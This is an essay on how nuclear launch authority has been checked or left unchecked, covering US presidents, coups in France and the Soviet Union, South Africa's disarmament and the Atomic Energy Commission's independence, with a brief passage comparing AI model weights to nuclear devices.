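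According to TIME, the story was public by 25 August 1974, when the New York Times put it on the front page. A senior Pentagon official told the newspaper that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and order them to block "the constitutional process". That sounds more like a worry about troops in Washington than about missiles. The same official called the concern hypothetical, and Schlesinger said he had taken care not to interfere with the legal chain of command.

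Some journalists reply to Kutler that Schlesinger would not have risked putting such an instruction in writing. That is reasonable, but it only explains why documents might be missing. The evidence fits a more modest version of the story, in which Schlesinger asked Brown to watch for irregular orders. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone ever told a nuclear command centre to hold a launch order. Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021) still repeated this stronger claim without qualification.

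### Milley in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what could stop an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley went over the launch procedures with senior officers and told them to involve him if an order came. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say the United States was not planning an attack.

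In a memorandum to Congress that September, Milley wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join the conference that authenticates the order and make sure the president was fully informed. By this account, Milley had lawfully reminded officers of a procedure that already included him but gave him no power to stop a launch. If he instead meant that they should wait for his agreement, he was claiming an authority that no law gives him.

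Knight-Boyle notes that officers would not have been obliged to follow Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions. An officer who held back a lawful order at their request could have faced a court martial. There is also a democratic objection to such interventions, even for people who welcomed them. A general who can quietly block one president's orders can block the next president's for worse reasons, and voters would not find out until afterwards.

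So the controls tightly restrict subordinates but hardly restrict the president. The controls on subordinates have lasted through every change of president because they protect each president's authority from everyone else. Whatever Schlesinger and Milley arranged lasted no longer than their time in office.

No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but that does not prove the system works. Kos researched each president's experience of sole authority for *A Sobering Duty* and found that most were horrified by the plans for nuclear war and tried to avoid using the weapons, though many made nuclear threats. They consulted their advisers but did not always take the advice. The restraint came largely from the presidents themselves, and fourteen presidents are a small sample. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of launching without good cause, there would still have been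 about a 23 per cent chance that none of them did (0.9^14).

### Requiring a second consent

In November 2017 Congress held its first hearing in 41 years on changing the president's launch authority, according to Betts and Waxman (2018). They propose requiring two certifications before a launch, unless the country is under enemy attack. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to act for them. Betts and Waxman argue that depending on officers to disobey the president without clear legal backing is unreliable and bad constitutional practice.

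A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, first introduced during the Obama administration, would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the current text, which counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that someone has already made a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Some object that a president would ignore the law, but Sirota replies that it would also give commanders grounds to refuse.

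Critics object that requiring a second official's consent weakens deterrence. An enemy who expects American leaders to argue may doubt that they will respond, and if the second official is dead or out of reach, the country could be unable to respond. Both plans answer much of this objection by letting the president order retaliation alone. An hour's delay matters much less in a first strike, because the president chooses when to launch it.

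The threat of first use is part of what the United States offers allies who fear a large conventional attack. The Markey-Lieu bill would weaken this threat considerably, because it requires a declaration of war before first use and Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. Requiring certificates from two cabinet members would hardly weaken it, because an enemy would expect both to sign in a real emergency. But if both can be expected to sign, the certificates might do little to restrain a president who appointed both officials. Like any second signature, they would help most with a president who is only briefly impaired.

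Another difficulty is deciding when an attack has begun. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, describes second use as a response to a nuclear, chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack that threatens the state's existence. The Markey-Lieu text includes only a nuclear attack. It is also unclear whether a strike has happened while the missiles are still in flight. A wider exception makes it easier for a president to claim that it applies.

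Knight-Boyle also thinks that giving unelected officials what amounts to a veto over the commander-in-chief is unlikely to survive a constitutional challenge, and is undemocratic in any case. The constitutional objection is stronger against a general veto than against a certificate of legality, since a president has no lawful power to order an illegal strike. But an attorney general who wrongly refused to sign would still block a lawful order, and there would be no time to appeal.

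She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real solution is to abolish them. That seems too pessimistic about certificates for first use, since most of her practical objections don't apply to them. Certificates would be a weak check, but the law now requires no check on the president before a launch.

Other advocates of reform, William Perry and Tom Collina, would instead reduce the pressure on the president by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch them on warning of an attack. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Even if Perry and Collina are right, their plan protects mainly against a hasty decision, because a president who calmly decided to strike first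 could still use submarines.

### India's council

Other nuclear states share the decision to use nuclear weapons somewhat more widely. According to War on the Rocks, almost all of them claim to have some version of a two-person rule, and many, unlike the United States, give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff.

In India, by contrast, the authority to use nuclear weapons is formally collective. In January 2003 its government announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, could authorise their use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out the Political Council's directives. India also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to major biological or chemical attacks, and for many years it reportedly kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. It therefore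 had less need to decide within ten minutes.

The council may be a weaker check than it looks. The government has not published rules for what happens if members disagree, and a prime minister usually chooses the ministers who would sit on it. Still, the prime minister would have to explain an order to the council before it became valid, which no American president has to do.

### Law and practice in 2025 and 2026

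Congress has not changed the law. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025, and in May Representative Scott Peters proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify to Congress that any first-strike order is valid and legal. The Congressional Research Service also lists bills to adopt a policy of no first use, and one that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order in an undeclared war.

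Congressional support for the Markey-Lieu bill has fallen from 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate in 2019 (Whitlark, 2019) to 26 and 7 for the new version by early 2026. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion article, adds that no committee had held a hearing on it. Voters seem more worried than their representatives. In a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2023, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

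*Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in September 2026 that the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. More options may let a president choose a smaller strike over a catastrophic one, but they also add to the prepared plans that crews can carry out quickly.

The war with Iran has made the question of sole authority urgent. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* lists remarks by Trump between April and September that campaigners read as nuclear threats, including one about an "ultimate alternative" that he hoped never to use. On 15 October he said that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but no law binds him to that statement.

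In April a former CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes during a meeting about Iran. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reports that the White House denied the claim and that nobody has corroborated it. The claim spread widely even though the chairman has no such power. Many people apparently assume that such a check exists.

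CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* reports that some Democrats want to use their new majorities in Congress to end the Iran war. Democrats could also pass a bill on nuclear first use if they won enough Republican votes in the Senate, but they could not override a veto by Trump. A future president could sign such a bill, but Knight-Boyle doubts that any president would willingly limit his own authority.

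## Nuclear weapons during a coup, a state's collapse and a handover of power

Nixon's officers knew who the president was in August 1974, however erratically he behaved, but French and Soviet officers in charge of nuclear weapons have sometimes had to work out whom to obey. In Algeria in 1961, a general received one order from his government and the opposite order from rebels. In 1991, the Soviet defence minister was among the men who locked up the president. South Africa's last white government dismantled its nuclear weapons before it gave up power, so its successor did not inherit them.

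*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs and from interviews that participants gave years later. Sokolski warns in the preface that some of them may have had reason to embellish or lie, and their accounts contradict each other on several important points.

### France, April 1961

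In early 1961 France had about 480,000 military personnel in Algeria fighting an independence movement. Many of the officers had helped Charles de Gaulle return to power in 1958 because they expected him to keep Algeria French. When he began to speak of a sovereign Algerian state, four generals rebelled. They seized Algiers during the night of 21 April and announced on the radio that the army had taken control of "Algeria and the Sahara" (Vaïsse, 2021, *The Algiers Putsch*).

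At Reggan, in the Sahara, engineers were preparing a plutonium device for France's fourth nuclear test. General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, reported to Paris, but the base got its supplies from Algiers. De Gaulle's government told him to explode the device on or after 24 April, about a week before the engineers' latest planned date. Maurice Challe, who led the revolt and knew Thiry from the air force, telephoned him and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry answered, "Yes, yes, we'll see," according to Yves Rocard, a physicist who helped to lead the French programme.

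Thiry hesitated for about a day. The general commanding French forces in the Sahara had joined the rebels and was pressing him to wait. Some troops at the base also sympathised with the rebels, and the base commander kept his armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. A heavily guarded convoy set off for the test tower with nothing on board, while an engineer reportedly drove the nuclear part of the device there in a small Citroën. Thiry's team detonated the device at 6.05 a.m. on 25 April. Nobody at the base knew that the four generals had given up about four hours earlier.

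There are three accounts of why the test went ahead. The traditional one is that France blew up the device to keep it from the rebels. This account rests mainly on a short article from 1968 and a book from 1987. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, dismissed it in 2008 after talking to former French officials. He seems to have changed his mind, because RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) introduces his later book on the episode by saying that the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device".

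Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on France, thinks that de Gaulle and Thiry had different motives. Three people who had worked for de Gaulle, including his defence minister, said he brought the test forward to show who was in charge. De Gaulle expected the revolt to last only three days, so the test had to come soon to have any effect. If he had feared a theft, he could have ordered Thiry to destroy the device at once. Thiry, however, was living beside soldiers he did not trust. His engineers urged him to hurry, partly for that reason and partly because the rising heat was making their instruments unreliable.

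This third account fits the evidence best. A leaked classified French report put the explosion at 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons, when the engineers had expected 6 to 18. A fault in the timing or preparation of the neutrons that start the chain reaction caused the low yield. Pierre Billaud, the engineer in charge of the device, blamed heat and sandstorms and said that in normal circumstances Thiry should have postponed the test. Thiry had the authority to postpone it but went ahead.

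Even if the rebels had captured the device, they could not have used it as a weapon. They would have had to build a substitute for the test-tower machinery that carried out the final assembly, and a new way to set off the explosion. They could still have used the bomb to put pressure on Paris, but they made no serious attempt to capture it. That would have meant flying perhaps a thousand soldiers a thousand miles south when they needed them in the coastal cities.

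The revolt led de Gaulle to strengthen his position. In 1962 he proposed that voters elect the president directly, partly because he thought a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons needed a mandate from voters. The reform made it harder for generals to challenge a president but placed no new limits on the president. During an earlier uprising, in January 1960, one of de Gaulle's ministers had suggested, apparently half in jest, using the first French nuclear device against the insurgents in Algiers.

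### Gorbachev's briefcase, August 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, planned to sign a treaty on 20 August 1991 that would have moved much of the central government's power to the country's republics. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup*, the plotters timed their coup to prevent the signing. They included the vice president, Gennady Yanaev; the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov; and the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police.

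Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast. The officers who looked after his *Cheget*, a briefcase through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, were in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from where he was staying. Yazov and Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the general staff, each had one too. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) contains a translation of the testimony that the officers later gave to prosecutors.

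At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August the officers' equipment showed that all their lines had failed, and the television went blank. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer that this was how it should be and that the president knew about it. Their headquarters in Moscow heard that a rockslide had damaged the cable. The off-duty officers had no telephone or radio at their lodgings and learned of the coup the next morning, when a border guard colonel gave them a transistor radio. Someone erased the briefcase's memory, and on the evening of 19 August the general staff flew the briefcase and the officers to Moscow. Gorbachev got control back on 21 August, about 73 hours after he lost it.

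The plotters could do this without breaking any codes because the KGB ran the president's telephones and supplied his bodyguards. The officers with the briefcase also let the KGB decide who could enter or leave. Tsypkin concludes that the weakness was political rather than technical.

Researchers disagree about who could have launched Soviet missiles during those three days. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet Union, believes that the other two briefcases gained full powers once the president's was out of contact. The designers would have had good reason to allow this, so that the country could still retaliate if an attack killed the president. If Sokov is right, the plotters could have raised the alert level, and could have launched missiles if the early-warning system reported an attack. He does not know whether they could have launched without such a warning.

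Tsypkin reports instead that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases. The colonel in charge of the equipment testified that nobody could command the strategic forces without the president's terminal. But the head of the commission supervising the Soviet defence industry said that the general staff could order a retaliatory strike without the president. The technical details are still secret, and the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

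The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted the coup would succeed. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say the three agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces. The rocket forces' commander also visibly lowered the alert level of his mobile missiles, possibly to reassure Washington. Another account is that he recalled the missiles to base to supervise their crews.

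However, Sokov found evidence that an order from the plotters did reach nuclear forces. A submarine commander said that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert on 19 August, ready to fire even from the pier. An airman from a base near Khabarovsk, in the far east, said that staff loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft and gave the crews envelopes with arming codes. The alert eased within hours. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but could not stop an order that came from above him. This account relies on the recollections of two men, one of them anonymous. If they are right, the service chiefs' agreement provided less protection than Tsypkin suggests.

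Foreign governments could not tell what was happening. On 21 August, the Soviet foreign minister said that the command structure had not changed "in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). The American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured (National Security Archive, 2021). Bruce Blair told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union had designed a system that let its top leaders fire unmanned missiles by remote command, bypassing the chain of command. With such a system, plotters who gained full control at the top would not have needed launch crews to obey them.

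The government responded by taking the president's bodyguards away from the KGB in September and its communications in December. It did not change the nuclear command system, so the armed forces still take over if someone cuts off the president. The new arrangement had its own weakness. When Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had a heart attack in 1995, the chief of his security service illegally took the briefcase from him, reportedly saying, "Whoever has the button has the power."

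### Four states with Soviet weapons

The Soviet government had started to bring its nuclear weapons home before the coup. In January 1990, during violent unrest in Azerbaijan, nationalists reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. In an anonymous interview, a participant told Sokov that a crowd blocked the runway as bombers were about to fly the weapons out, and that one crew fired its cannon into the concrete until the crowd ran. A second source confirmed the outline of this account.

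The scare led Moscow to withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most of the republics. By the spring of 1991 they probably remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This may have been the most useful decision of the period, because Moscow soon lost the ability to make such withdrawals. In October 1991 two leading scientists begged Gorbachev to move the remaining weapons to Russia while he could. Foreign ministry experts doubted that the other republics would allow it.

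When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Gorbachev gave his nuclear briefcase to Yeltsin. Yeltsin was supposed to consult the presidents of the other three states by conference telephone before using nuclear weapons, but they had no means of stopping him. Shaposhnikov and his chief of staff held the other two briefcases. They ran a joint command that reported to all the new governments, so in practice no government controlled it. By March 1992, Russian officials who answered only to Yeltsin held all three briefcases.

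Ukraine could not launch the missiles on its territory, but it began to win over the people who looked after them. By the end of April 1992, officers in all the strategic units in Ukraine had sworn allegiance to it. In May, the staff of two weapons stores began to swear allegiance too. That gave Ukraine physical control of some warheads, though it still lacked the codes to arm them. Russian rocket experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control in nine months.

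A Ukrainian military study advised against trying to keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on the country's territory. Ukraine could not afford the industry needed to maintain them, and the long-range missiles could not hit anything as close as Moscow. The United States also made clear that it would judge the new states largely by whether they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to join in May 1992, and the last warheads reached Russia in 1996. Sokov doubts this would happen again, because the United States may not have as much influence and spare money in the next such crisis as it had then.

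In return Ukraine received aid and, in December 1994, a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Vladimir Putin broke the promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The promise depended on the goodwill of whoever governed Russia, while the transfer of the warheads lasted through every change of leader because no later government could easily reverse it.

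### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa's white government secretly built six nuclear devices and had begun work on a seventh. The state arms company, Armscor, kept the two halves of each device in separate vaults, and only the head of government could authorise putting them together. Tertrais recalls that in 1987 Leonard Spector, an American expert on the spread of nuclear weapons, wondered what would become of the programme when white rule collapsed.

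F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and decided within months to end its nuclear weapons programme. On 26 February 1990 he gave a written order to dismantle the devices. Engineers took out the highly enriched uranium, melted it down and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and accepted international inspections that September, without admitting that it had had a bomb. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March 1993. Thirteen months later the country held its first election open to all races, and Nelson Mandela became president.

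The International Atomic Energy Agency had to check South Africa's claim that its weapons no longer existed. Its inspectors visited the former weapons buildings, examined the remaining parts and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. In their most important check, they used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared this with the amount in South Africa's stores. The two amounts were consistent, and the inspectors found no sign of a hidden device. Such estimates always have a margin of error, and Sokolski lists South Africa's past production among the cases where weapons uranium is difficult to account for.

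De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed the bomb because the threat had receded. In 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent and the Cold War was ending. These events came just before his decision, so his explanation fits the timing well. It explains less well why officials also destroyed the design documents, which would have been easy to keep in case the threat returned.

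De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation, and the bomb was an obstacle. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear states, South Africa could not join while it had nuclear weapons, so de Klerk disarmed first. He may have stayed silent for three years because an early confession could have caused a scandal just as foreign governments were beginning to lift their sanctions.

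Many people suspect a third motive, that the government did not want the African National Congress, Mandela's party, to inherit nuclear weapons. The written order came 15 days after Mandela left prison, and destroying the blueprints would have made it harder for a successor to start again. But de Klerk had made his decision before Mandela's release, when it was far from certain that his party would lose power within five years. He also kept the uranium in South Africa, under inspection, and it passed to Mandela's government. If he had mainly feared his successor, he would probably have sent it abroad.

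The first two explanations are therefore enough to account for what de Klerk did. The third could still have influenced him or his officials, who would have had little reason to write it down. Whatever his motive, his government acted while it still had full control of the weapons, so their safety never depended on who won the election. One can object that this was undemocratic, because a president whom most South Africans could not vote for made a permanent decision on their behalf. Mandela's government accepted the decision and campaigned against nuclear weapons.

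### When the leader causes the disorder

In China the leader himself caused the disorder. In 1966 Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution and urged young Red Guards to attack officials he considered disloyal. Mark Stokes writes in his chapter on China that engineers at the main weapons factory split into rival factions that September. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas, which some people took to be an unauthorised test. Early in 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and a regional commander threatened to seize the test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

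Two of Mao's senior colleagues limited the damage. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear programme, had the nephew's group intercepted, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, put the army in charge of the factory in March. They relied on a special unit, separate from the missile force, to keep the warheads, and by 1969 the unit had begun moving the main store to a remote mountain area. China still stores most of its warheads centrally and away from its missiles, so this arrangement has outlasted several leaders. It protected the weapons from Mao's followers and rivals but not from Mao himself, who chaired the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, to which the unit ultimately answered.

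### Good control or good luck

Tertrais finds that four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons, excluding Israel, have had severe political crises that affected the weapons' security or control. He believes that turmoil in France and China led to hurried nuclear explosions. He also argues that every nuclear state has two conflicting aims. Its weapons must always work when the right person gives the order, which favours spreading them out and delegating authority, but they must never work otherwise, which favours locks and central storage. Governments have tended to prioritise the first aim.

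Even a peaceful change of leader can disrupt control of nuclear weapons. When Lyndon Johnson became president in 1963, an official discovered that the codes for authenticating his orders had gone six months without an update. In 1981 the new French president, François Mitterrand, left his launch codes at home in the suit he had worn the day before. Pakistan's case was more serious because it was deliberate. After the country's military ruler died in 1988, the new president kept the nuclear programme's secret files instead of giving them to the prime minister. When he had to retire in 1993, he handed them to the army.

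No rebel, plotter or successor is known to have exploded or sold a weapon in any of these crises. People have long disagreed about whether good control or good luck explains this. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that luck was not the explanation and that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. He had been more cautious in 2013, warning against betting that the same care would continue for another 60 years.

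Other contributors to Sokolski and Tertrais are less confident than he is. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan point out that the fate of the French device depended on one man, who actively considered the rebels' request. Peter Feaver finds some comfort in the Soviet case, because the officers kept a sense of professional duty during the political collapse, but on balance he thinks it supports the pessimists.

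These writers largely agree about what happened, but differ over how much credit the system deserves for one person's good sense. The system deserves credit if its selection and training of officers meant that almost anyone in the post would have done the same. That is plausible for the Soviet service chiefs, since three of them reached the same view. It is less plausible for Thiry, who took a day to decide and might have decided differently if the revolt had been going better. Four crises, like fourteen American presidents, are too few to prove that the controls were good.

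### What software lacks

Some of these protections would work for AI. A company or government can divide the access keys to a model between two people, much as Armscor divided its devices between two vaults. Three of the most important protections have no clear counterpart for AI, because an AI model is a file.

The French device could be in only one place at a time, so Thiry knew whether he had it, and the rebels could get it only by taking it from him. Someone who copies all of a model's weights gets a complete working model and leaves the original where it was, so its guards may never know. Theft of nuclear material can also go unnoticed, but it is slow. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over five months, taking 50 to 70 grams at a time so that each theft looked like normal waste. He still had too little for a bomb.

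Nuclear weapons are easier to count than copies of an AI model. South Africa had six devices, and even the huge Soviet arsenal consisted of objects with serial numbers. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former Russian security chief, claimed that dozens of portable nuclear devices were missing. The head of his search commission said in 2004 that the commission had matched the records to the weapons. A developer can list the copies of a model that it made itself, but not those that someone else made in secret. Hardware is easier to count, because the largest models need a great many specialised chips to run, and inspectors can find and count data centres. But the same chips also do ordinary work, and counting them does not show which models they are running.

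Destruction is the hardest of the three to reproduce with AI. The inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium in storage with what the plant could have made, because uranium cannot be copied and is very difficult to produce. No similar comparison works for an AI model. A government that did not trust its successor could delete every copy it knew about and invite inspectors to confirm that its computers held none, but the inspectors could not rule out that an official had kept a copy for the next leader or for himself.

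## The Atomic Energy Commission and the independence of agencies

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, in 1946 to run all American nuclear technology, and tried to make it hard for any one president to control. The Commission kept custody of the atomic bombs in 1948, when President Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces. It lasted until 1975, through five changes of president, and is probably the closest American precedent for an AI board that could refuse a president's request.

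### The design of 1946

In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed serving military officers to run the new agency. Many scientists from the bomb project campaigned against it, and Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the Commission the bomb factories, the laboratories and the weapons. It also made the government the sole owner of the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, so no private company could run its own reactor.

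Five civilian commissioners ran the agency. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and chose the chairman, but could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". After a short first period, they were to serve five-year terms, with one term ending each summer. A president who took office in January would therefore wait almost two and a half years to appoint a majority, unless a commissioner resigned or died.

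Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Most joint committees can only study a subject and give advice, but this one could send bills to both chambers, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it 30 days to examine nuclear agreements with other countries before they took effect. Its members also had time to learn the subject. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, served on the committee from its start until he retired at the end of 1974, and dealt with six presidents in that time.

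Party politics disrupted the staggered terms almost at once. The first commissioners' terms all ended in August 1948, and Truman wanted to reappoint them for terms of different lengths. The Republicans controlled Congress and expected to win the presidency that November, so they did not want Truman to fill seats for years ahead. They extended all five terms to 1950 instead, but Truman won the election.

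### The Commission under six presidents

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons was the best-known feature of the Commission's design, and presidents ended it by instruction, without any change in the law. The 1946 Act let the president direct the Commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, so Truman's refusal to do so in 1948 had been his own choice. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he sent nine bomb cores to the air force. Eisenhower transferred many more weapons, and in 1967 Johnson gave the Defense Department custody of the rest. There was a practical reason for the transfers, since forces that might have to respond within minutes could hardly collect their warheads from another agency.

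The commissioners could still give a president unwelcome advice. In 1949 their scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners voted three to two against it. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

Oppenheimer's advice later counted against him. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the head of the joint committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the Commission suspended his security clearance. After a hearing in April and May 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting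 contract was due to expire.

Dismissal protection did not help Oppenheimer, who was an adviser, and some of the pressure on him came from inside the Commission. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was an old opponent and received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Three of the five commissioners were Truman's appointees, so the staggered terms had by then produced the mixed membership Congress wanted, but two of those three voted with Strauss. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

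The 1954 Act let private companies own reactors under licence, which caused a different problem. The Commission now had to both promote nuclear power and decide whether each plant was safe. In 1956 its safety advisers said they lacked enough information to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commissioners gave the builders a construction permit anyway and withheld the advice from the public. The joint committee objected, and in 1957 Congress made such reports public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without serious harm to the public.

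The joint committee disliked the secrecy, but it too wanted reactors built quickly, so it seldom pressed the Commission to be more cautious. By the early 1970s the Commission had few defenders outside the industry. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the Commission had failed to apply a new environmental law properly to reactor licences. In October 1974 President Ford signed the act abolishing it, and it closed the following January. The joint committee lost its legislative powers in 1977.

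Congress split the Commission's work between a regulator and an energy research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

| Function | Where it went | President's power to dismiss those in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and building warheads | Department of Energy, since 2000 through its National Nuclear Security Administration | At will |
| Keeping finished warheads | Defense Department, which had them all by 1967 | At will |
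| National laboratories such as Los Alamos | Department of Energy, which hires contractors to run them | At will over the department's leaders |
| Licensing and inspecting civilian reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | For stated causes only, until a 2026 court ruling put this in doubt |
| Oversight by one joint committee | Several ordinary committees of Congress | None |

Almost all of the Atomic Energy Commission's work has continued in the half century since it was abolished, which is a success for stewardship. But only reactor licensing remained independent. The functions closest to military power all went to officials whom the president can fire at will.

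### How long agencies last

The Commission lasted 28 years, which was fairly long for an American agency. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed more than 400 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 per cent no longer existed by the end of the period. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, had suggested that agencies last longer. It found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. But organisations that had already survived until 1923 were likely to be more durable than most, a bias Lewis avoided by following agencies from their creation.

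On the rough assumption that each agency faces the same risk of termination every year, Kaufman's figures imply a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year. Lewis's figure implies nearly 5 per cent if the government also created the agencies he studied at a steady rate. That risk would end half of any new group of agencies within about 15 years. The true risk surely varies with an agency's age and importance. Terminating an agency also need not end its work, as the Commission's history shows.

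Lewis found that changes in political control were a major cause of agency termination. Agencies were at greater risk once their opponents gained power, and stewardship has to survive that situation. In later work, including *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he found that agencies with more insulation from the president lasted longer. Insulation may not fully explain this, because Congress might give the most protection to the agencies it most wants to keep. Still, the finding gives some support to the designers of 1946, who thought that fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal would help.

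### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

A public body is an independent agency if a statute lets the president dismiss its heads only for stated causes. Such limits raise a constitutional question because the president claims a removal power, the constitutional power to dismiss executive officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent and described the president's removal power very broadly.

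The legal basis for independent agencies comes from a dispute that began in 1933, when President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law protected FTC members from dismissal without cause, in the same words that Congress later used for the Atomic Energy Commission. Roosevelt gave no cause in his one-line letter. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC used none of the president's executive power because it mainly did "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work to help Congress and the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this basis.

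President Trump tested the precedent as soon as he returned to office. He dismissed dozens of protected officials and argued that the limits on dismissal were unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of at least eight agencies sued. In March 2025 he removed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In June, also without stating a cause, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom he had first nominated in 2020.

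The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) settled the FTC case on 29 June by six votes to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument for the majority runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president.
2. He cannot do all the work himself, so other officials use his power on his behalf.
3. They answer to him only if he can dismiss them, and he answers to the voters for what they do.
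4. Making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court are all uses of executive power.
5. The FTC does all of these, so Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing its members at will.

The majority relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the first Congress about who could dismiss the heads of the new government departments. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, replied that the Constitution does not mention such dismissals and that the early evidence is much more mixed. She named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies likely to lose their independence.

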